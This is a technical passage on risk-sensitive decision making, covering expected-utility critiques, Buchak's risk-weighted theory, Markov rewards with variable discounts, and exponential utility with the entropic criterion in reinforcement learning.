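Those who reject the second premise think of utility as a real quantity, such as the strength of a person's desire, that exists before anyone offers them a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between two cups and none. The first cannot tolerate a second cup. The second would enjoy it as much as the first cup but wants to be sure of having some coffee. The vNM method gives both a concave utility for coffee, which seems wrong for the second drinker, who values both cups equally. Hansson's *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement* (2012, first published in 1988) belongs to this tradition. As its title suggests, the difficulty is that a choice between gambles depends on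 both how much a person values the prizes and how they feel about risk.

One reply is that utility only has to predict choices, so the theory can treat a dislike of risk and a declining taste for coffee alike if they produce the same choices. Stefánsson objects that people also use utility to explain choices and to advise on them. An adviser who recommends a gamble because it has the highest expected utility needs a utility that does not depend on the client's attitude to that gamble.

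The economist Ken Binmore offers a better defence. He grants that vNM utility leaves out any thrill or dread of gambling, since the rule for compound lotteries excludes it, but argues that this makes the function more useful, because nobody could use a u that included the thrill of betting to predict choices that involve no bet. This answers the example of the casino-goer who enjoys the spinning wheel, but it is a weaker answer to the example of the second coffee drinker, who cares a lot about the worst case and may feel nothing about gambling itself.

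### The Allais choices

The case against the first premise goes back to the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In one version, a lottery draws one of 100 tickets, and the chooser faces two separate decisions:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L₂ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₃ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
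| L₄ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. In the first pair they will probably win nothing either way, so they choose the larger prize. In the second they can have a million for certain and don't want to risk it.

No utility function is consistent with both choices. With amounts in millions, preferring L₁ to L₂ means that 0.1u(5) + 0.01u(0) is greater than 0.11u(1), while preferring L₄ to L₃ means that the same sum is less than 0.11u(1). Tickets 12 to 100 cancel in both comparisons, as independence requires, leaving the same choice in each. Changing the curvature of u does not remove the contradiction, because it holds for any values of u(0), u(1) and u(5).

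Savage, one of the founders of expected-utility theory, made the Allais choices himself, then decided they were a mistake and changed them. Others defend the choices by redescribing the outcomes. They say that someone who draws ticket 1 under L₃ has turned down a certain million, so their outcome is "$0 and regret". This may have a lower utility than plain $0, which removes the contradiction. A utility function over histories can represent this if the history records that the agent turned down a sure million. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice seems to violate the theory, no choice can count against it.

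Matthew Rabin criticised expected utility on different grounds in 2000. If an expected-utility maximiser refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. The first refusal implies that the value of a marginal dollar falls to at most 10/11 of its previous level with each further $210 of wealth, and a decline that steep puts a finite limit on the utility of any prize. Curvature is thus a poor explanation for caution about small sums, though the argument requires the refusal to persist across a wide range of wealth. It does not apply to the square-root agent, which accepts the gamble once it is rich enough. Rabin suggested instead that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

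### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory that treats the second coffee drinker and the Allais choices as rational. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, presents a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed over i from 2 to n

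Here r is a function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that occurs with probability 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

In Buchak's example, a person chooses between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser narrowly prefers it. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10, and the person takes the job. With r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88.

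This gives a precise meaning to risk aversion about utility, and we can infer it from choices. An agent whose utility equals the amount of money, with r(p) = p², values the flip between 11 and 0 at ¼ × 11 = 2.75, exactly as the square-root agent does. The two agree on every gamble between a single prize and nothing. But if each first receives 100, the square-root agent's value for the flip rises to 5.43, while the other's stays at 2.75. Buchak proves more generally that preferences satisfying a weaker set of axioms determine r uniquely and u up to a positive affine transformation. The theory also permits the Allais choices. With u = √x in millions and r(p) = p², L₁ has a value of 0.022 against 0.012 for L₂, and L₄ has a value of 1 against 0.992 for L₃.

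The main objection concerns choices that unfold over time. Suppose the chooser learns, before deciding, that the ticket is not numbered 12 to 100. Both of Allais's problems now offer the same choice, a sure $1 million or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If they choose the same way in both, they go against their original preference in one of them. They can avoid this only by letting the prizes on tickets already ruled out influence their choice. Critics also point out that a risk-weighted agent will sometimes refuse free information. Buchak argues that none of these objections shows that only expected-utility maximisers are rational.

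*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises a different worry, that such an agent's preferences no longer match its estimates of what each option is worth. But this assumes that the right estimate is the expectation, which is close to the point in dispute. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) consider expected utility too restrictive, but they do not think that Buchak's theory handles risk adequately either.

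The question remains open for people, but the objection from choices over time matters in practice for a designer, because a reinforcement-learning agent makes decisions in sequence and often replans. Bowling and colleagues add that how people behave is separate from which goals they can state, so the Allais choices do not show that a designer's goal must violate independence.

### Is a reward a score or a utility?

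Shakerinava and colleagues use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably, and under that usage a risk-sensitive objective looks like the confusion described above. Mihatsch and Neuneier, who wanted control strategies that take variance into account, used "reward" in another sense. A reward can be a physical score, such as money or the number of cans collected. Aversion to spread in the total score is then coherent, and a concave utility over the return expresses it. Rewards can also be increments of the designer's vNM utility, in which case maximising their expected sum already provides all the caution the designer wants.

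Treating one as the other makes the agent either too willing to take risks or too cautious. Suppose a designer has a utility of √x for money and would accept 2.75 in place of the flip. An agent that maximises expected money will demand 5.5. If the designer instead rewards the agent with √x and then, to be safe, has it maximise the expected square root of that reward, its utility for money is the fourth root of x, and it will give up the flip for as little as 11/16, or about 0.69.

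A designer cannot tell from the numbers in a reward function alone whether they are utilities or scores, but can find out by considering a gamble. Suppose the can-collecting robot receives a reward of 1 for a can and −3 for a rescue. If these rewards are utilities, the designer should be indifferent between nothing happening and a gamble with a 75% chance of one can and a 25% chance of a rescue. If the designer would rather have nothing happen, either the rewards are scores or the penalty for a rescue is too small.

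## When a step-by-step reward can carry curvature

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If the hypothesis covers goals that include caution about the total, some reward must encode that caution. The change in utility at each step is such a reward, but it may depend on the whole history. Whether a Markov reward can also encode the caution depends on the shape of the utility function and on whether the discount may vary between transitions.

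### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues make the hypothesis precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over finite histories. The goal doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. They then ask which preferences fit a Markov reward r(t) and discount γ(t), both of which may depend on the transition t.

Write t·A for the lottery A with the transition t placed in front of every history. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires each transition t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

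- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of the vNM utility u, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting t first therefore multiplies the difference in value between any two continuations by the same factor, γ(t). If γ(t) is 1 and a fair coin decides between two histories, the agent is indifferent to which of them t delays.

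The theorem is that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four vNM axioms if and only if they have a utility with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the empty history has utility 0. To derive it, let B be the empty history and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The difference equation becomes u(t·A) − r(t) = γ(t)u(A), which is the formula. In the other direction, r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A), and the difference equation returns. Three transitions in a row have the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), so ordinary discounting is the case in which γ(t) is constant.

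A designer can find r(t) and γ(t) from a few comparisons. Experiencing t once has utility r(t), and experiencing it twice has utility r(t)(1 + γ(t)), so the two utilities determine γ(t) unless r(t) is zero. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward and the discount from preferences this way. Its running time depends only on the number of observations and actions.

If γ(t) is below 1, the second occurrence of t adds less than the first, which is how curvature can enter. Under a fixed discount, no scores for single harvests could express the two-harvest household's preference for losing exactly one harvest over an even chance of losing both or neither. A discount that reduces the value of next year's harvest only after a good year can express it. Suppose a good harvest has a reward of 1 and a discount of ½, while a bad one has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Two good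 harvests are then worth 1.5, one good harvest is worth 1 in either order, and none is worth 0. An even chance of two good harvests or none has an expected utility of 0.75, so the household prefers exactly one.

### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a condition that is easier to interpret. Under their memorylessness axiom, an agent's preference between lotteries depends on its current state, not on the history that led there. Putting the same transition t before every lottery therefore leaves their ranking unchanged. Two vNM utilities with the same ranking differ only in zero point and scale, so u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L), where the multiplier m(t) is positive but may exceed 1.

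Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number. Their statement of the result also allows γ(t) = 0, but a zero makes the agent indifferent to everything after t, which memorylessness forbids.

A memoryless agent can choose its best action from the current state alone. After a history τ, a future h gives it a total utility of u(τ) + m(τ)u(h), where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers so far. Neither u(τ) nor m(τ) depends on what the agent does next, so both are the same for every option. The Bellman argument in the first section relied on past reward adding the same constant to every option, and multiplying every option by the same positive number also leaves their ranking unchanged.

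Surprisingly, memoryless preferences can still favor a combination of two routes that are each worse on their own. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes to a junction and then between two routes onward. The first choice is between a reward of 2 that multiplies later reward by 0.1 and a reward of 1 that leaves later reward unchanged. The second is between rewards of 10 and 9. The routes worth 2 and 10 are better on their own, but together they have a utility of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the other two have a utility of 1 + 9 = 10.

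Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule this out with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose two lotteries each contain, with the same probability, a part that begins with the same history. Under additivity, replacing that history in both with another that ends in the same state never changes which lottery is better, even if the remaining parts of the lotteries differ.

The axiom forces every multiplier to be 1. An equal chance of h or the empty history is trivially as good as itself. By additivity, we may place t in front of h in one copy and in front of the empty history in the other, and the agent will remain indifferent:

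½[r(t) + m(t)u(h)] + ½ · 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(h)

Hence m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) is not zero. The utility is a plain sum of rewards, and the agent is correlation neutral.

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) had already compared prospects instead of histories and found a multiplier that can exceed 1. A prospect is a state and a policy to follow from it. Pitis chose prospects because a finished trajectory does not show how the agent would have behaved in a dangerous region that it risked entering but did not enter.

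Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the past, and adds three axioms to the expected utility axioms. One of them, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before an action and just after it, while the environment's response is still unknown. The resulting discount factor depends on the state and action, and may exceed 1 at some steps as long as there is discounting in the long run.

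Pitis uses an example to show why a fixed discount is too restrictive. A walker is on one of three parallel paths along a cliff and can jump down a level but cannot climb back. Pitis assigns plausible utilities to seven routes. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit five of these utilities give the other two routes the wrong utilities and rank them in the wrong order. Every other fixed discount below 1 fails as well.

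Pitis also proves that there is always a reward with a fixed discount that gives the optimal policy its correct utility. That reward may assign the wrong utility to other policies, which could mislead an agent only if it fails to find the optimal policy.

### A fixed discount leaves no room for curvature

In their Theorem 2, Skalse and Abate consider two Markov rewards that share a fixed discount γ of at least 0.5. If the returns, G₁ and G₂, rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some constant a and some positive constant b.

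The two rewards therefore also rank every gamble the same way. By contrast, the utility functions x and √x rank all sure amounts of money the same way but rank some gambles differently. With a fixed discount, a designer who has chosen how a Markov reward ranks sure outcomes cannot separately choose an attitude to risk.

Therefore, no Markov reward has a return equal to the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's return, except in trivial cases such as a constant return. Skalse and Abate define exponential utility as 1 − e^(αc) with α above 0, but this falls as the outcome c rises, so the exponent should have a minus sign. The error does not affect their result, which covers exponents of either sign.

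A simplified version of the proof resembles the way that von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility, with shares of discounted time in place of probabilities. Suppose that three transitions have rewards x < y < z. Compare a trajectory that earns y at every step with one that mixes x and z. If the steps that earn z carry a share q of the total discounted weight, the two trajectories have equal returns when

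q·z + (1 − q)·x = y

A second reward function that ranks trajectories the same way must also give these two trajectories equal returns. Its reward for the middle transition therefore lies the same fraction q of the way from its reward for the lowest transition to its reward for the highest. This holds for any three transitions, so the second set of rewards differs from the first only in zero point and scale.

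The argument requires a mixture for every share q between 0 and 1. Such a mixture always exists when γ is at least ½, because each step then has no more weight than all later steps combined.

Taking the square root of each reward does not get around the theorem. It can change choices that involve no chance, as in the choice between two payments of 5 and a single payment of 10.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem holds when γ is below 0.5, but it fails for some of these values. For example, when γ is 0.1, assigning rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 to three transitions ranks all trajectories the same way as assigning them 0, 0.6 and 1, yet the two reward functions are not affinely related. The rankings match because the first step at which two trajectories differ determines which is better. All later steps together can change the return from that step on by at most about 0.11, which is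 less than the smallest gap of 0.4 between rewards. Similar examples exist for every γ below one third. This construction fails between one third and one half, where the question remains open. It matters little in practice, since designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more, as Skalse and Abate note.

The theorem also covers trajectories that the environment makes impossible. If we consider only the possible ones, a step-by-step reward can carry curvature. Skalse and Abate's example is an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent can reach each state in only one way and earns nothing more after the end of a branch. The state therefore determines what the agent has collected so far. For any function f, the designer can set the reward at step k, counting from 0, to the change in f(G) divided by γᵏ. Discounting cancels the division, so the new return equals f(G) up to a constant. The single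 choice between a sure 5 and a coin flip for 11 or 0 is a small tree, which is why taking the square root of the rewards worked there.

Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight. To build such a reward, the designer must know the environment in detail, and the reward may produce different behaviour in other environments. Adding a single loop that lets the agent reach the same state with different reward totals breaks the construction.

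### Exponential utility as a discount

Exponential utility of the undiscounted return fits a Markov reward once the discount may depend on the transition. Let λ be positive and let u = 1 − exp(−λG), where G is the plain sum of rewards. If the first transition t earns r and the remaining history h earns G(h), then

u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−λr) · exp(−λG(h))

Since exp(−λG(h)) equals 1 − u(h), this becomes

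u(t·h) = [1 − exp(−λr)] + exp(−λr) · u(h)

This is Bowling and colleagues' recursion with a reward of 1 − exp(−λr) and a discount of exp(−λr).

Suppose λ = 0.1 and the environment pays one unit at a time. Each unit then has a reward of 0.095 and a discount of 0.905. Five units add up to a utility of 0.393, and eleven add up to 0.667. A coin flip between eleven units and none has an expected utility of half that, or 0.334, so the agent takes the sure five. The utilities are the same if the 5 or 11 units arrive in a single payment, whereas taking the square root of each reward gives a total that depends on how the payment is split.

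The new reward, 1 − exp(−λr), can also be read as the agent's chance of winning a prize worth 1 on each transition, in a process that stops as soon as it wins. The new discount is then the chance that the process continues, and u is the agent's overall chance of winning. Because a second win would be worth nothing, the agent would rather spread its chances across different outcomes of the coin than concentrate them on one.

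The discount stays between 0 and 1 only if no reward is negative. With λ = log 2, for instance, a reward of −1 stays −1 but has a discount of 2. After a loss the agent is on a steeper part of its utility curve, so later rewards matter more. Bowling and colleagues' axiom excludes discounts above 1, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's multiplier allows them. In a process that never stops, repeated losses can make the product of the discounts grow without limit, and the utility may then not exist. For a risk-seeking agent, with λ below 0, the utility is exp(−λG) − 1 and the discount is still exp(−λr), which exceeds 1 whenever a reward is positive.

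This is consistent with Theorem 2, which assumes one fixed discount below 1 for both rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences uniquely determine the multiplier at every transition where later events matter. So a constant discount could reproduce exponential utility only if exp(−λr) were the same at all those transitions, which would require them all to have the same reward.

The derivation also requires the original return to be undiscounted. If G is discounted by γ, the first equation becomes u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−λr) · [1 − u(h)]^γ. The right-hand side is no longer affine in u(h), so in general even a discount that depends on the transition cannot reproduce it.

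Exponential utility is also the only curved utility of the undiscounted total that works this way, if rewards can be any size. A memoryless agent must make the same choice between two gambles however much reward it has already collected. This property is called constant absolute risk aversion, and only linear and exponential utilities have it. The square-root agent is not memoryless, because its choices depend on how much it has already collected.

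### Offsetting an early draw

Bowling and colleagues use a two-step example to show what happens when a goal depends on past reward. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1, here with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores policies by the mean-variance criterion, which is the expected return minus β times the variance of the return.

| Choice of second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 3 |
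|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Opposite of the draw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as the draw | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25β, and offsetting the draw scores 1, so offsetting is best when β is above 2. The agent then gives up an available unit of reward half the time to make its total certain.

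If both draws lead to the same state, no Markov reward can make offsetting the only optimal policy. Under a Markov reward, the first draw adds the same amount to the utility of both choices and may scale the difference between them, but it cannot reverse their order. An agent that strictly prefers choosing 1 after drawing 0 therefore cannot strictly prefer choosing 0 after drawing 1. If the reward makes the agent indifferent between the two choices, offsetting is optimal, but so is every other policy.

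The designer can fix this by adding the running total to the state. The agent then makes its choice in one of two states, with a total of 0 or a total of 1, and the reward can differ between them. For example, let the utility of a final total T be −(T − 1)², and reward each step with the change in this utility. Choosing 1 then earns 1 from a total of 0 and −1 from a total of 1, while choosing 0 earns nothing from either. An agent that maximises the expected sum will offset the draw. The agent must be able to see or remember the total, because its choice cannot depend on a total that only the designer tracks.

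The repaired reward has the right optimal policy, but no reward on the enlarged state reproduces the mean-variance ranking of all policies. When β = 3, an agent that always chooses 1 after drawing 0, and chooses 1 two-thirds of the time after drawing 1, has a mean of 4/3, a variance of 2/9 and a score of about 0.67. This policy is a random mixture of offsetting, which scores 1, and always choosing 1, which scores 0.75, yet it scores lower than either. No expected sum of rewards can produce this ranking, because a mixture's expected sum always lies between those of the policies it combines.

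Bowling and colleagues attribute the example to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, which explains why enlarging the state restores the optimal policy. But the mean-variance criterion also violates independence, and enlarging the state does not remove that violation.

How much the agent must remember depends on the utility function. Pitis's general construction treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. Under exponential utility of the undiscounted total reward, the agent needs to remember nothing beyond the original state. Under square-root utility, it generally also needs the running total, which may take infinitely many values. Reward machines, one of the formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare, attach only a finite memory to the reward, so they can track the total exactly only when it takes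 finitely many values.

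## Exponential utility of the return

An agent with exponential utility of its undiscounted return does not need to remember the reward it has collected, so planning for it is almost as easy as planning for an agent that maximises expected return. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published the planning method in 1972. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) regard Howard and Matheson's paper as the first in the field and the source of the term "risk-sensitive".

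### The entropic criterion

An expected exponential utility of 0.334 doesn't tell a designer how much reward a policy is worth, but the certainty equivalent does. Under the utility 1 − exp(−λx), with λ above 0, the certainty equivalent c of the return G satisfies exp(−λc) = E[exp(−λG)], so

c = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λG)]

This is the entropic criterion. It ranks policies exactly as expected exponential utility does, since c rises whenever the expected utility rises. With λ below 0, the same formula gives the certainty equivalent of a risk-seeking agent, whose utility is exp(−λx) − 1. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have not agreed on a sign for λ. Many papers omit both minus signs, so a positive parameter in those papers means the agent seeks risk.

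For small λ, the criterion is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The Arrow–Pratt measure of this utility is λ at every level of wealth, so the earlier approximation for the price of a small gamble gives

c ≈ E[G] − (λ/2)·Var(G)

The next term in the expansion in powers of λ is λ²/6 times the third central moment, which is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high returns. If the return has a normal distribution, this term and all later ones are zero, so the approximation is exact.

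For the coin flip between 11 and 0, the criterion is −(1/λ) log[½(1 + e^(−11λ))]. The agent compares this with a sure 5.

| λ | Certainty equivalent of the flip | Mean − (λ/2) × variance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.94 | 7.01 | flip |
| 0 | 5.50 | 5.50 | flip |
| 0.02 | 5.20 | 5.20 | flip |
| 0.033 | 5.00 | 5.00 | almost indifferent |
| 0.1 | 4.06 | 3.99 | sure 5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −9.63 | sure 5 |

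At λ = 1 the approximation fails, because it values the flip at less than its worst outcome. The exact criterion always lies between the worst and best outcomes, and it approaches the worst as λ grows. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, warn that outside the conditions where the approximation holds, exponential utility combines infinitely many moments of the return, which makes it hard to interpret and λ hard to choose. A designer can still choose λ by deciding what sure reward is as good as a given gamble. For example, being indifferent between this flip and a sure 5 implies a λ of about 0.033 per unit of reward, and this number changes if the unit does.

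### The Howard–Matheson recursion

Suppose that γ is 1 and that the process ends after a fixed number of steps. Write Wₙ(s) for the highest entropic value the agent can get from state s with n steps left, and set W₀ to zero. If the agent takes action a, receives reward r, lands in s′ and collects a further G′ from there, then

E[exp(−λ(r + G′))] = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−λr(s, a, s′)) · E[exp(−λG′) | s′]

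A risk-averse agent wants the left side to be as small as possible. All the factors on the right are positive, so it should make the last one as small as possible in every s′, and the smallest it can reach is exp(−λWₙ₋₁(s′)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/λ gives

Wₙ(s) = max over actions a of −(1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−λ[r(s, a, s′) + Wₙ₋₁(s′)])

This recursion takes the certainty equivalent of the next reward plus the value of the next state, where the ordinary Bellman equation takes the mean. A risk-seeking agent maximises the left side, which leads to the same recursion. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the recursion to Howard and Matheson and study which other criteria planning can optimise in this way, which a later section covers.

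Reward already collected does not affect the decision, because an amount b multiplies exp(−λG) by exp(−λb) for every option and so adds b to each option's value.

In one example, an agent with λ = 0.1 chooses between two doors. The left door leads straight to the choice between a sure 5 and the coin flip. The right door has a 40% chance of giving a reward of 12 and then offering the same choice, and a 60% chance of ending the process with no reward. Working backwards, the agent values the choice at 5, because it would take the sure amount. The left door is therefore worth 5 and the right door is worth −10 log(0.6 + 0.4e^(−1.7)) ≈ 3.96, so the agent goes left. An agent that maximises expected return values the choice at 5.5 and the right door at 0.4 × 17.5 = 7, so it goes right.

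The agent with exponential utility would take the sure 5 behind either door, but an agent with utility √G would switch to the flip after collecting 12.

The recursion picks one best action for each state and number of steps left, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) adds that the resulting policy is also optimal for every later part of the problem, which is not generally true of other risk measures.

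Exponential utility attracted engineers because it has a recursion on the original states, which mean-variance control lacks. Smith and Chapman recount that Jacobson extended exponential utility to linear systems with quadratic costs in 1973, and that later applications include missile guidance, inventory control and satellite attitude control.

### Infinite values

If the number of steps is unbounded, the entropic value may be infinite. In *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, Liu and Koenig (2012) give an example in which each attempt to reach a goal succeeds with probability ½. The agent can choose an action that costs 1 per attempt or one that costs 2. With either action, it is certain to reach the goal eventually, and the mean total cost is 2 for the first action and 4 for the second.

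Now let λ = log 2, about 0.69. With the cheap action, the agent succeeds on attempt t with probability 2^(−t), and exp(−λG) is then 2^t. Each t contributes 1 to the expectation, which is therefore infinite. The expectation for the expensive action is also infinite. Both actions have an entropic value of minus infinity, so the criterion ranks them equally, even though the cheap one costs less for any number of attempts.

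The penalty for a long delay can grow faster than its probability falls. The sum is finite only if λ is below log 2 for the cheap action and below (log 2)/2 for the expensive one. The value of the cheap action falls steeply as λ nears its limit, from −2.11 at λ = 0.1 to −3.88 at λ = 0.6 and −8.35 at λ = 0.69.

Liu and Koenig note that the optimal value is finite for a risk-averse agent if no reward is negative, and for a risk-seeking agent if no reward is positive, because the exponential utility is then bounded. Discounting also keeps values finite, but it complicates the optimal policy.

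### An adversary who changes the odds

A risk-averse agent with exponential utility behaves exactly like a risk-neutral agent whose opponent can change the odds at a price. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)], which measures how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Let P be the true distribution over trajectories under the agent's policy. For λ above 0,

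−(1/λ) log E_P[exp(−λG)] = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/λ)·KL(Q ‖ P) }

The proof identifies the opponent's best Q. Let Z = E_P[exp(−λG)], and define Q* by multiplying the probability of each trajectory by exp(−λG)/Z, which shifts probability towards low returns. Then, for any Q, log(Q/Q*) equals log(Q/P) + λG + log Z. Taking the mean under Q, dividing by λ and rearranging gives

E_Q[G] + (1/λ)·KL(Q ‖ P) = −(1/λ) log Z + (1/λ)·KL(Q ‖ Q*)

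The opponent minimises the left side over Q. On the right, only the last term depends on Q, and its minimum is zero, at Q = Q*. The minimum of the left side is therefore −(1/λ) log Z, the entropic criterion.

If λ is below 0, the last term is never positive, so Q* gives a maximum instead. The criterion becomes the maximum over Q of E_Q[G] − (1/|λ|)·KL(Q ‖ P). A risk-seeking agent thus behaves as if the odds will shift in its favour, with the same penalty per unit of divergence. Noorani and colleagues call the risk-averse attitude pessimistic and the risk-seeking one optimistic.

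On the coin, with λ = 0.1, the opponent chooses the probability of 11 and pays 10 times the divergence from a fair coin.

| Probability of 11 | Mean of the flip | Opponent's payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.50 | 0 | 5.50 |
| 40% | 4.40 | 0.20 | 4.60 |
| 25% | 2.75 | 1.31 | 4.06 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 3.68 | 4.78 |
| 0% | 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

The opponent minimizes the total by setting the probability to about 25%, which gives the certainty equivalent of 4.06. At λ = −0.1, a helpful player replaces the opponent and raises the probability to about 75%. The mean is then 8.25, and subtracting the penalty of 1.31 gives a certainty equivalent of 6.94.

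In a process with many steps, the divergence between two trajectory distributions is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The opponent can therefore change the transition probabilities one step at a time and pay as it goes. If the agent's policy is deterministic, the Howard–Matheson recursion becomes

Wₙ(s) = max over a, min over q of { Σ q(s′)·[r(s, a, s′) + Wₙ₋₁(s′)] + (1/λ)·KL(q ‖ P(· | s, a)) }

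where q is the opponent's choice of probabilities for the next state. If the policy is random, the opponent may also tamper with the agent's own random choices.

The formula explains why a criterion about spread can also protect against errors in the model. Noorani and colleagues use it to bound the probability of a low return when the distribution of altered trajectories stays within a given KL divergence of the original. But the divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to anything that has zero probability under P, so the opponent can only change the odds of events that were already possible. Their experiment varies the length of the pole in the cart-pole task. The physics of the standard task has no randomness, so a longer pole produces movements that had zero probability in training. The bound therefore does not cover a change in pole length, and any robustness to it needs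 another explanation.

### Discounting makes the policy depend on time

With discounting, the return is r + γG′, where G′ is the discounted return from the next step on. Then

exp(−λ(r + γG′)) = exp(−λr) · exp(−(γλ)G′)

The agent evaluates the rest of the process with γλ in place of λ. A step later the parameter is γ²λ, and so on towards zero. The value must therefore carry the parameter with it:

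W(s, λ) = max over a of −(1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−λ[r(s, a, s′) + γW(s′, γλ)])

The best action in a state can now depend on how many steps have passed, as Chung and Sobel described in 1987. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 chooses between a sure 5 and the flip at every step, starting at step 0. Its effective λ is 0.035 at step 10 and 0.031 at step 11. The choice switches near 0.033, so the agent takes the sure 5 through step 10 and the flip from step 11 on. It switches because a payment of 11 at step 11 adds only about 3.5 to the discounted return, and an agent with exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are small.

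To follow this plan, the agent must keep track of time. If it replanned at step 11 with λ reset to 0.1, it would take the sure 5 and depart from its original plan.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove that for any λ and γ, every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that stops depending on time after a finite number of steps. Earlier work had stated this result, but they found parts of its proof hard to verify and wrote a new one. They also show that one fixed policy is optimal for all λ from zero up to some small positive value. Because this range includes λ = 0, that policy also maximises expected return. A risk-averse agent can therefore start out cautious and eventually behave as a risk-neutral agent would.

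### Static and nested entropic risk

The criterion so far is static. Its nested version takes the certainty equivalent at every step with the same λ. Write CE_λ for the entropic certainty equivalent over the possible next states, and suppose that the reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. The two recursions are

static: W(s, λ) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · CE_γλ[W(s′, γλ)] }

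nested: V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · CE_λ[V(s′)] }

The two are the same if γ is 1. With discounting, nested risk keeps λ fixed, so, as in the standard problem, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and each round of repeated substitution shrinks the error by a factor of γ. In the repeated choice above, a nested agent with λ = 0.1 takes the sure 5 at every step.

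But the nested value is not a certainty equivalent of the discounted return, and it cannot be calculated from the distribution of the return alone. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a payment of 11 arrives in two days, again with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The static value is 3.49 regardless of when the coin is tossed. The nested value is 3.39 if the toss is tomorrow and 3.29 if it is in two days, so the nested agent is more cautious and prefers an early toss.

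Mortensen and Talebi treat the choice between static and nested criteria as a modelling question. A static criterion may allow an agent to enter a dangerous state as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays under control, which is unacceptable in some safety-critical applications. A nested criterion limits risk at every step, but may be too conservative. The static criterion is better suited to a designer who cares about a final total, such as money at the end of a year. The practical argument for nesting is that the policy does not need to track the time step.

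### Learning from samples

Q-learning is a standard way to learn a policy without a model of the environment. The agent keeps an estimate for each state and action, and after each step it moves the estimate a little towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. This works because, on average, these sums equal the quantity in the Bellman equation.

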